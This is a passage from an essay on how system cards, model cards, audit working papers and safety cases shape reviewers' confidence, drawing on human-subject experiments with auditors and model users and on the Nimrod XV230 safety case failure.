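People were also much less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure, which is reasonable if the wording matches the probability the model assigns to its answer. To test the effect of such a match, Steyvers and colleagues went back and selected the responses in which the wording happened to fit that probability. With these responses, participants' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

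Expert reviewers are in a better position than these participants, who had little specialist knowledge and chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. The effect could also level off or reverse between a hundred words and 200 pages, because readers may get tired or suspicious of such a long document. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people treat length as a sign of quality even when it isn't one.

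Detail can also stop people from noticing a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw only the model's predicted price, while others also saw how the model had calculated it, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The last apartment in the first experiment had an unusual layout, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high.

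People who could see the calculation had the cause of the error on their screen, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the national average and got the same result.

The likely reason was information overload. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. In the third, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who later saw its calculation corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. This evidence is weaker because it compares separate experiments, but it suggests that reviewers could take the easy precaution of writing down which results would worry them before they open a system card.

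Seeing the model's calculation did not clearly make people feel more confident. In the first experiment, people shown a simple model's calculation rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people shown only a more complicated model's prediction. In the second, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. But readers can be too confident without feeling surer than before if they miss a result that should have lowered their confidence.

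### Model cards and downloads

Two research teams have tested model cards on the people who use them. The experiment in *What's documented in AI?* took place on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One of the paper's authors, who worked there, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The team added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. To allow for changes that had nothing to do with the cards, they made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone:

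> effect of a card = change in downloads with a new card − change in downloads without one

In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, against 2.4 percent for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect.

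The paper's suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing. The holiday fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models as well. It is safer to treat the experiment as one positive result and one null result from a small number of models.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people had become too confident, or that they had good reason to be confident. People download models to test them, and may then reject them. A card that explains how to install a model could increase downloads without changing anyone's opinion of its quality. A good card should also reduce downloads by people the model doesn't suit. If a card for a medical model says that it performs badly on children's scans, and a children's hospital decides not to use it, the card has worked even though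 the model gets one fewer download. To measure warranted trust, researchers would need to know which models suit which users, and whether the cards lead people to the suitable ones.

The paper's survey of existing cards has the same limitation. The 44 percent of Hugging Face models that had a card accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, but organizations with popular models may be more likely to write cards.

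About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, but only 17 percent had one on limitations and 15 percent had one on test results. Most of the cards therefore give readers more to read about the model but little help in judging it. The 100 most downloaded models had longer cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards, and 39 percent of those longer cards included limitations.

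### Do risk reports make readers more cautious?

A card that focuses on what could go wrong might have a different effect. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 cards from Hugging Face and found that only 14 percent mentioned risks. Of those, 96 percent had text identical to that in a small set of other cards. Their tool, also called RiskRAG, drafts a more specific report. It looks up the risks listed for similar models, adds reports of real incidents, and uses a language model to turn these into a list of risks for particular uses, with suggestions for reducing them. It ranks risks higher if they have already caused harm or affect many uses.

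The studies involved 181 people. Sixteen developers helped with the design, and another 50 compared RiskRAG's reports with the risk sections of ordinary cards. Those 50 had to write to a manager asking for permission to use a model in hiring, and to be candid about the risks. Of them, 74 percent preferred the RiskRAG report. They also rated it higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 out of 5, against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). These results don't show whether the report improved their judgement.

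In the main experiment, the other 115 participants (developers, designers and media professionals) each chose between two models for a media company task, such as subtitling broadcasts, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then read a risk report on the two models and an account of a real failure, such as a speech model inventing violent language during pauses. After that, they could change their choice, and they rated their confidence again. Everyone did this twice with different models, once with the original cards' risk sections and once with RiskRAG's reports.

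Developers and media professionals were less confident after reading about risks, while designers showed no significant change. The drop in confidence looked larger with RiskRAG than with the ordinary cards, and Rao and colleagues connect this to participants' more cautious comments. But the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three groups, so the experiment leaves open whether a more specific report lowers confidence more. Because everyone read about an incident, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the reports from that of the incident.

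There is better evidence that RiskRAG improved the reasons people gave. After reading its reports, developers named more risks and more ways to reduce them, and both developers and designers gave better arguments for their choice. Some of this may be copying, since a report that names more risks gives people more to repeat. Three of the paper's authors did the scoring. They agreed closely, but scorers from outside the project would have been more reassuring.

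The experiment also could not show whether the participants' new level of confidence was more accurate. To study how people deliberated, the researchers chose pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, so there was no correct choice to compare the participants' confidence with. A warning helps people who start out too confident, but it makes people too doubtful if their confidence was already about right.

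None of these experiments asked reviewers to judge a system card or a safety case, and the effect of frontier AI documents on readers has to be inferred from other kinds of text and reader. The Hugging Face cards were short, and their readers were choosing a tool for a job rather than deciding whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Professional auditors do work closer to a safety reviewer's, and researchers have run experiments on them too.

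### Which details raise confidence, and which raise caution

An explanation from the Center for the Study of Intelligence fits most of the results. More detail about things the reader has already considered, or about things that don't matter much, makes a conclusion seem better supported but has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy improves when readers get a more accurate figure for something important, or learn that they were paying attention to the wrong things. In a system card, a sentence on what refusal tests cannot show would help a reader more than five more tests like the previous five, which would mostly add confidence.

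Readers become more cautious when a text gives them a reason to doubt its conclusion. The models' statements that they were not sure had this effect. Contradictory information can do the same, according to the Center, and accounts of real failures probably can too, if they caused the fall in confidence in the RiskRAG experiment. Frontier developers sometimes publish such doubts. Anthropic, for example, admitted it was uncertain about Opus 4.6 and biological weapons, which should make readers less confident. But the card containing that admission is very long, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, greater length raised confidence on average across answers that sounded sure and unsure.

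Caveats help readers only if they are stronger when there is more reason for doubt. In the experiment, wording that matched the model's own probability helped people because it differed between strong and weak answers. If a developer puts the same caveat in every model card, readers can't use it to tell safer models from more dangerous ones, so they can only ignore it or trust every model a little less. Many model cards have this problem. Among the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 89 percent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, often a general one, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production.

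A specific warning also has to be easy to find. In the apartment experiment, people overlooked the strange apartment when they had the model's whole calculation to read, but a short note was enough to fix this. A developer could likewise put the test result that fits its safety claim worst in the summary, with an explanation, instead of leaving it on page 180. This requires that the developer has noticed the result and wants reviewers to see it.

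## What have experiments on auditors found?

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and much of their evidence comes from the company itself. A junior auditor usually runs the tests and records them in working papers. A manager or partner then reviews the papers and decides whether to accept their conclusions. AI developers make release decisions in a similar way, because the teams that test a model write up their findings for senior staff who did not run the tests.

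Researchers know much more about auditors' mistakes than about safety reviewers' mistakes, because they can plant a problem in a practice case and count how many auditors find it. Auditors often do less about a problem when someone else has prepared the material, and they judge it more leniently when the file also contains a lot of good news. But they sometimes make the opposite mistake and disregard evidence they should have used.

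### Complacency and bias

Psychologists describe two ways people rely too much on automated systems. Automation complacency means that people check a tool or process less because they assume it works. Automation bias means that people use an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. It causes errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which someone follows the aid's bad advice.

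In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and bias and attributed both to how people divide their attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. Experts are prone to it as well as beginners. The Anthropic staff who used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it, under time pressure, worked in much the same conditions.

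Reviewers can become complacent about the process behind a system card, even though the card is not an automated aid. If a test has worked for five earlier models, a busy approver may not ask whether it still works for the sixth.

### A fraud warning in somebody else's charts

Auditors increasingly use charts and other data tools that a colleague has made. Li, Brazel and colleagues tested whether this affects their work in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2023). They gave 173 auditors in the Netherlands, who had four and a half years' experience on average, a practice case about a manufacturer's sales. Reported sales had grown, in line with the budget, the industry and related accounts, but the company's workforce, floor space and number of customers had shrunk. Auditors treat this pattern as a warning of fraud, because a company that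 reports higher sales while it gets smaller may be inventing them.

Everyone could look up the underlying figures. Most participants also had five charts, one of which showed the warning, and the researchers gave them different accounts of where the charts had come from:

- Some auditors "built" the charts. They wrote down which data they would use, read how many hours they had supposedly spent on the work, and drew one chart that did not contain the warning. The researchers then gave them the same finished charts as everyone else.
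- Others learned that a colleague, Sam, had made the charts.
- A larger group learned the same and also read a memo from Sam, which listed the hours spent on choosing, collecting and checking the data.

The case put all the auditors under pressure, with a nearly spent budget and an approaching deadline. They estimated what sales should have been and decided whether more testing was necessary. The researchers also recorded whether the auditors would follow up on the specific warning by testing it, asking the company's management about it or telling their own manager.

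| Group | Wanted more testing | Would follow up the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Built the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

Auditors who inherited the charts were about half as likely to want more testing as those who had built them. They were also less likely to follow up on the warning, but the evidence for this is weaker, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

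Whether the memo helped depends on the measure. The difference between 34 and 26 percent could easily be chance, but the difference between 47 and 21 percent is hard to explain by chance. North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, a press release about the published version, gives only the smaller difference. In it, Joe Brazel, one of the researchers, calls that result "substantially better". The release also describes the 54 percent as auditors who wanted more work and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. In the working paper, that figure covers everyone who wanted more testing, whether or not they mentioned the warning.

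When asked afterwards about inconsistencies in the data, auditors who had inherited the charts and those who had built them did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned them, so the inheritors had not simply failed to see the problem. The groups also had similar confidence in the charts' reliability, so complacency does not explain the result very well. Li and colleagues think the difference is due to psychological ownership, the feeling that work is one's own, which makes people feel responsible for what it reveals. When asked how much they felt they owned the charts, the builders averaged 4.7 out of 10 and the inheritors 3.6.

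Why the memo would work is less clear. Ownership did not explain its effect across the whole group, and the effect appeared only among auditors who scored above average for empathy. In that group, 55 percent of auditors with the memo followed up the warning, compared with 11 percent of those without it, but these subgroups are small. Many participants also misremembered the case. More than half of the auditors who had no memo but recalled that Sam had made the charts thought that Sam had supplied a memo.

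The researchers gave another group only the raw figures, without charts. Of these auditors, 53 percent followed up the warning, compared with 21 percent of those who inherited the charts, although both groups had the same data. The figures-only group spent 42 percent longer on the data than the chart builders did and opened the raw figures 73 percent more often. They were not significantly more likely than the inheritors to ask for more testing, so the advantage is uncertain. The result is still worrying for system cards, because their readers mostly look at other people's charts and usually don't have the raw figures.

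The result for Sam's memo, a long account of the hours spent on testing, is more encouraging. The memo seems to have made auditors more likely to act without making them trust the charts more, even though readers could easily take such an account as a reason to relax.

### Forms with last year's answers

Audit firms often save time by giving staff a form that already contains last year's answers. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested the effect of this practice on 111 junior auditors with an average of about 14 months' experience. The auditors rated 19 risks at a client from 1 to 5. Since the previous year, eight risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. Some auditors worked on a form with the old ratings and evidence filled in, while others had a blank form and could look up the old answers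 in a separate file.

Auditors with the filled-in form recognized fewer of the 14 changes but did better on the five unchanged risks, where the old answer was still correct. Bonner and Majors suggest that people stick with an existing answer because, when unsure, they may infer that the firm finds it acceptable, because they may expect to regret wrongly changing it more than wrongly keeping it, and because keeping it takes less effort.

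In an earlier experiment with the same task, reminders to be sceptical and not to rely on past audits had not helped. This time, the researchers gave some auditors more specific guidance, which explained that the firm cared about whether a risk had gone up or down, not about its exact rating. It said this was because auditors who miss a rise may test too little and overlook an error in the accounts, while those who miss a fall waste time. With this guidance, auditors who had the filled-in form did about as well on the changed risks as auditors with a blank form and no guidance, and they did no worse on the unchanged ones. The guidance seemed to help users of the filled-in form more than users of the blank one, but the evidence for this difference is only marginally significant.

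AI developers now release new models every few months and can consult the last risk assessment each time. A team that copies the previous model's ratings and edits them where something seems different is in the same position as these auditors, and so is a reader who skims whatever looks familiar from the last card. A general instruction to read carefully may not help them much. It might be better to ask reviewers to decide whether each risk has increased or decreased since the last model, and to explain why missing a change would matter.

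### More evidence, milder verdicts

The format of a memo can change its author's verdict. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, used a case about a real client that had experienced fraud. Auditors assessed its control environment, meaning the attitudes, rules and supervision that ought to prevent fraud, and justified their assessment in one of three kinds of memo:

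- a supporting memo, with evidence for the auditor's own conclusion
- a balanced memo, with the important evidence on both sides
- a component memo, with the important evidence on both sides for each part of the control environment

The component memo seems the most thorough, but the auditors who wrote one thought the company was better protected against fraud than the other auditors did. The type of memo also affected the judgements of the auditors who reviewed it.

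In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis later updated the case and paired each of 54 preparers with a more senior reviewer. The case contained 126 pieces of evidence. After writing their memos, the preparers rated four serious weaknesses in the company's controls from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). Each reviewer read the preparer's memo and ratings, then gave their own ratings.

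| Memo | Pieces of evidence in it | Share that was positive | Preparers' rating of the weaknesses | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21 | 44% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Balanced | 28 | 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Component | 52 | 63% | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Writers of component memos were more lenient about the weaknesses and less accurate. Their ratings differed from those of three audit partners by an average of 2.9 points, compared with less than 1.7 points for the other preparers. They each wrote down more negative items than the other groups did, about 18 compared with about 13. But they also wrote down 33 positive ones, and each weakness seems to have counted for less among so many other items.

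Like a component memo, a system card has a section for each topic, and most of the results in most sections are good. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno pointed out that a company's controls can have more strengths than weaknesses even when someone is committing fraud. Similarly, a model with one dangerous capability may pass most of its tests, and a developer that reports every result gives the reader many good ones to weigh against the one that shows the danger.

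The supporting memo did no harm in this experiment, but we can learn little from that result about how one-sided a safety case might be. Like a safety case, the memo presented evidence for a conclusion, but its writers were free to reach any conclusion. They concluded that the company had problems, so most of the evidence they chose was negative. Someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe.

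Reviewers corrected much of the leniency. Those who read component memos rated the weaknesses 4.6, which was not significantly different from the other reviewers' ratings. But the correction came mainly from people with more experience of reviewing control environments, who averaged 3.8, while the less experienced half averaged 5.0. These averages are rough because each half had only about nine people. The reviewers also had all 126 pieces of evidence, whereas most readers of a system card have only the card.

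### Review as persuasion

A preparer usually wants the reviewer to accept the work. In 1997, Rich, Solomon and Trotman therefore described audit review as persuasion. On this view, the preparer considers the reviewer when deciding what to record and how to present it, and the reviewer tries to correct for this. Later researchers use "stylization" to mean presenting the evidence in a way that favours the preparer's conclusion.

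Authors can also slant a file without meaning to. *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation* (Ricchiute, 1999) studied how a senior auditor's decision affects both the file and the partner who relies on it. A companion paper, *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998), describes two experiments in which a senior made an initial decision about whether a client was likely to stay in business and then documented the evidence. A partner made the final decision from the file. The seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognized, and the order in which they arranged it affected the partners' decisions. A partner can confirm that every item in such a file is true without knowing what the senior forgot to include.

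Reviewers can sometimes adjust for the author's motives. In *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented*, Tan and Yip-Ow (2001) gave auditors a memo whose author had concluded that a client's major customer would, or would not, pay its debt. Some memos presented the evidence neutrally, while others emphasized evidence that supported the conclusion and played down the rest. Reviewers gave the author's conclusion less weight in some conditions than in others. Research on how well such adjustments work has produced mixed results.

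The kind of mistake a reviewer is looking for also matters. *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers* (Tan and Trotman, 2003) distinguishes errors in the conclusion from errors in the documentation. Anthropic corrected an error in the documentation when it changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of its June system card. A reader who spotted the mismatch had found a real mistake but learned nothing about whether the risk was actually very low.

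A preparer's feelings about a client's staff can affect the reviewer. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment in which reviewers learned what the preparer thought of the client's controller, the manager in charge of its accounts. The reviewers' recommendations could differ widely depending on whether the preparer had found the controller "extremely pleasant" or arrogant and condescending. An outside evaluator's remark that a developer's staff were open and helpful might influence a safety reviewer in a similar way.

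Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2006) compared electronic review with face-to-face review in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*. The form of review affected how well preparers documented their work, which in turn affected the reviewer's judgement. Perhaps people write differently when they expect to answer questions in person, which those who write system cards rarely have to do.

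### Tools that look impressive

A tool's reputation can make auditors more willing to agree with their boss. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors judged whether a client had valued one of its business units reasonably. The client's analysis contained planted errors that overstated the unit's value. The researchers told the auditors that their analysis tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market, and that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough.

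When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who believed the tool was sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner, while those who believed the same tool was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, auditors' beliefs about the tool made no difference. The researchers explain that auditors who thought they had a better tool expected more credit for reaching the partner's preferred conclusion. An approver at an AI company who knows that the chief executive is eager to launch might likewise find it easier to approve the launch if the tests look advanced.

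A tool can also make people less careful by giving too many warnings. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that practising auditors showed little professional scepticism in response to a data tool's warnings when it produced more false alarms. Someone reviewing automated alerts about an AI model's behaviour may likewise be inclined to dismiss the next alert after just dismissing forty harmless ones.

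### When auditors trust a machine too little

Auditors do not always defer to technology. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which auditors' distrust of an AI system helped the client's managers. The 170 participants, all senior auditors at the four largest firms, were auditing a bank's estimate of its losses on bad loans. Their own firm's analysis suggested that the bank had underestimated these losses and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors were told that human specialists had produced this analysis, and others that an AI system had. Both groups received identical evidence and identical descriptions of its reliability.

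The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing the loans. In one version, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly. In the other, it relied on its loan officers' judgement. Both methods produced the same figures, and managers could have biased either one, for example by choosing a favourable price index. The auditors then proposed an adjustment to the bank's estimate.

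| Bank's method | Average adjustment, evidence from human specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

Auditors discounted the AI system's evidence only when the bank's method looked systematic, and they then adjusted the bank's figure much less. The result is somewhat fragile, because the researchers had excluded 29 people who misremembered basic facts about the case. With them included, the combined effect of the AI system and the bank's method was no longer statistically significant. A safety case is also a systematic argument from the party that wants approval, so reviewers may plausibly be too quick to side with it against an AI tool that found a fault.

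Some of this distrust may come more from the auditor than from the evidence. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, describes two experiments in which experienced Dutch auditors received good advice that drew on an AI system. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skill heavily discounted the advice, while those who had written about their strongest skills discounted it less. A biologist who feels they know too little about machine learning might dismiss a sound automated test result for the same reason.

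### How far the comparison goes

The results apply most directly to approvers inside AI companies, who can question testers and delay a decision much as audit managers can. But approvers judge a product that their own employer wants to sell, a conflict of interest that auditors partly avoid by working for a separate firm, even if the client pays the bill. Approvers could therefore be swayed more by their boss's preferred answer than the 84 auditors with the sophisticated tool were.

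In the Dutch experiment, an auditor who noticed the warning could open the figures, question the company's managers or order another test. Outside readers of a published system card can usually do none of these things, however sceptical they are. Official inspectors also review auditors' work, although Bonner and Majors doubt that they catch most mistaken risk ratings, because inspectors would have to repeat much of the assessment to find them.

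Experience may protect safety reviewers less than it protects auditors. The audit managers who corrected the component memos averaged almost nine years in the profession, and auditors have many past frauds to learn from. Nobody has reviewed system cards for dozens of dangerous models and then found out which conclusions were wrong, so safety reviewers can become very familiar with the documents without getting much feedback on their judgement.

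Most of the experiments measured what auditors did or how they rated particular risks. Li and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 10, the risk that the sales figure was materially wrong. The builders averaged 5.17 and the inheritors without a memo 4.15, a difference that was only marginally significant. These ratings are not probabilities, so they can't show by how many percentage points an auditor was overconfident. But the experiments do suggest that a study of safety reviewers should measure what reviewers do as well as how confident they are. The Dutch auditors who inherited the charts trusted them no more than the builders did, but were only half as likely to ask for another test.

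## Have safety cases given false assurance in other industries?

Safety cases have given false assurance at least once with fatal results. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a fire risk that three organizations could have caught while they prepared and checked a safety case. None of them did, and fourteen people died. Engineers still disagree about whether the safety case method was partly to blame, and AI researchers have since joined the debate.

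### The fire on Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service, joining the Royal Air Force in October 1969. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated its loss for the British government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

On 2 September 2006, XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand in southern Afghanistan. As Haddon-Cave (2013) recounted in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the crew got a fire warning and a smoke warning within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air. Within a minute the aircraft lost pressure, and soon afterwards a crew member reported flames behind the right-hand engines. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw XV230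 explode at about 3,000 feet.

The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Fuel could collect there next to a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source. The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages, fitting the hot-air duct in about 1969, connecting an extra cooling system to it in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

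### The hazard on the list

From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that appears in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

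The safety case listed the danger that destroyed XV230 as Hazard H73. According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

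The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### Why the reviewers did not catch it

QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ had also sent someone it had not properly briefed to the critical handover meeting. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, did not read the reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit them.

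The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. If consulted, they might have pointed out the aircraft's history of fuel leaks.

The Nimrod reviewers were too sure of documents they had barely opened, whereas people in the experiments on information and confidence became too sure of themselves after reading more. BAE Systems had attached vague recommendations for "further work" to many of the open hazards, so a careful reader would have had reason to ask questions. Consultants who wrote military safety cases seem to have understood that a long document can reassure people who don't read it. Haddon-Cave found that they often made safety cases long to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor".

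The people involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how this assumption turned the safety case into a documentation exercise rather than an analysis. The ministry was also trying to cut its logistics costs by 20 percent in five years. According to *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the review on these cuts, safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda".

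At the inquest into the deaths, Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, admitted mistakes in the hazard assessment, Army Technology reported. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures and apologized.

The safety case probably did not create most of the unwarranted confidence in the Nimrod. The air force had flown it for decades without one and would very likely have kept flying it. But the handover meetings reassured the project team and QinetiQ, and a "Tolerable" rating removed a reason to keep investigating H73. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He condemned how these organizations had used the method, but still called safety cases "invaluable" eight years later.

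### Faults that other safety cases shared

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. For example, they gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. They were also written to argue that the aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe.

Many of these complaints had been made earlier about the railways. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, heard that operators relied on consultants to write their safety cases and produced them mainly to satisfy regulations. A former railway inspector, Major Holden, told him that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. AI auditors could do the same. Lee and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a developer's safety case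 is complete and its evidence authentic, but a bad argument could pass both checks.

Diagrams can give false assurance too. Engineers often draw a safety case as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks the main claim into smaller ones and links them to evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen charts that were yards long. He cited a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that complicated coloured charts dazzle people and make both authors and readers overconfident.

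### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, coined the term "probative blindness" for a wider problem, in which safety work reassures people without helping to prove or disprove anything. They see it in accidents, with hindsight, and in the everyday work of safety staff. They use historical instances to identify its features and causes, so that organizations can check how much they learn from their current safety work.

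QinetiQ had not read the reports when it approved BAE Systems' work on an aircraft with a catastrophic fire hazard, so it would presumably have approved the work on a safe aircraft too. Its signature was therefore about equally likely whether or not the aircraft was safe, which means it had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Anyone who took it as independent confirmation became more confident without gaining any evidence.

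Dekker (2024) traces a similar idea to the disaster researcher Barry Turner, who argued in 1978 that the administrative processes an organization sets up to prevent disasters can let risks grow unnoticed. This happens through ordinary features of organizational life, so it can happen even if everyone in the organization is honest.

A reviewer can look for probative blindness by asking which result would have changed the decision. If a developer can't name a test result that would have delayed its launch, the tests may still be informative, but the launch isn't evidence that the developer found the results reassuring.

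### Does arguing for safety bias the author?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hazard analysis gives engineers the opposite task of thinking of ways the system could hurt someone.

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, an engineer read Leveson as arguing that reviewers who work with safety cases are more likely to decide wrongly that a system is acceptably safe. When an argument fills hundreds of pages and the reader can't follow half the mathematics, believing it is close to an act of faith. But the engineer also warned against treating every flaw in an argument as proof of danger, because critics can find flaws in almost any safety argument and many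 systems with flawed arguments turn out to be safe enough.

Defenders of safety cases reply that safety work implies a claim of safety even when nobody writes it down. Drew Rae, who also co-wrote the paper on probative blindness, made this argument in a podcast episode (Provan and Rae, *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*). He argued that engineers look for hazards because they believe that finding and controlling them makes a system safer, and that writing this claim down lets a regulator check and dispute it.

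This reply is only partly convincing. An explicit argument makes the author's bias easier for others to catch, but does not reduce it. In the Nimrod case, the people who should have caught the bias did not read the argument.

A better defence of safety cases is that the alternatives fail too. Provan and Rae explain that governments turned to safety cases after accidents such as the 1976 release of toxic chemicals at Seveso in Italy and the 1988 destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, because regulators lacked the knowledge, staff and access to inspect every company effectively. The Nimrod's history supports this defence. Its manufacturers introduced all three design flaws before 2002, so years of checks under the older rules had already failed to remove the danger.

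Reviewers can also find gaps in a safety case when they have the time and authority to look. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, examined the safety case for a proposed reactor, the UK HPR1000. Its assessors studied a sample of the documents in depth and used independent analysis of key parts. They accepted much of the section on hazards inside the plant, but concluded that the future operator still had to identify some of the safety measures and justify them fully.

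Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but remove the incentive to assume that the equipment was safe. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. John McDermid and Kelly, at York, had suggested that authors argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and say where they still needed to act. Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

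*Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the Ministry of Defence considered the new name, "risk case", and rejected it. Its guidance still uses the term "safety case", but includes a section on what to do if a safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough. This section is useful to read before writing a safety case because it makes clear that a negative conclusion is allowed.

### How practitioners become confident

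Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with experience of real assurance cases. Assurance cases include safety cases and similar arguments about other properties, such as security. Barrett and colleagues cited these interviews as evidence that practitioners dislike numerical methods. The three most common ways of gaining confidence were having colleagues review the case, looking for specific reasons to doubt the argument (defeaters), and comparing the case with a checklist.

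The participants also explained why people don't use such methods. The methods create extra work, come with too little guidance, and produce subjective results that are hard to interpret, and practitioners aren't sure they can trust them. These worries apply to review as well as to more elaborate techniques. Two competent reviewers can disagree about a safety case, and nobody may be able to show which is right. Kelly warned that a safety case needs someone who can challenge its assumptions as well as someone who can write it, and that the skills to challenge it are too often missing.

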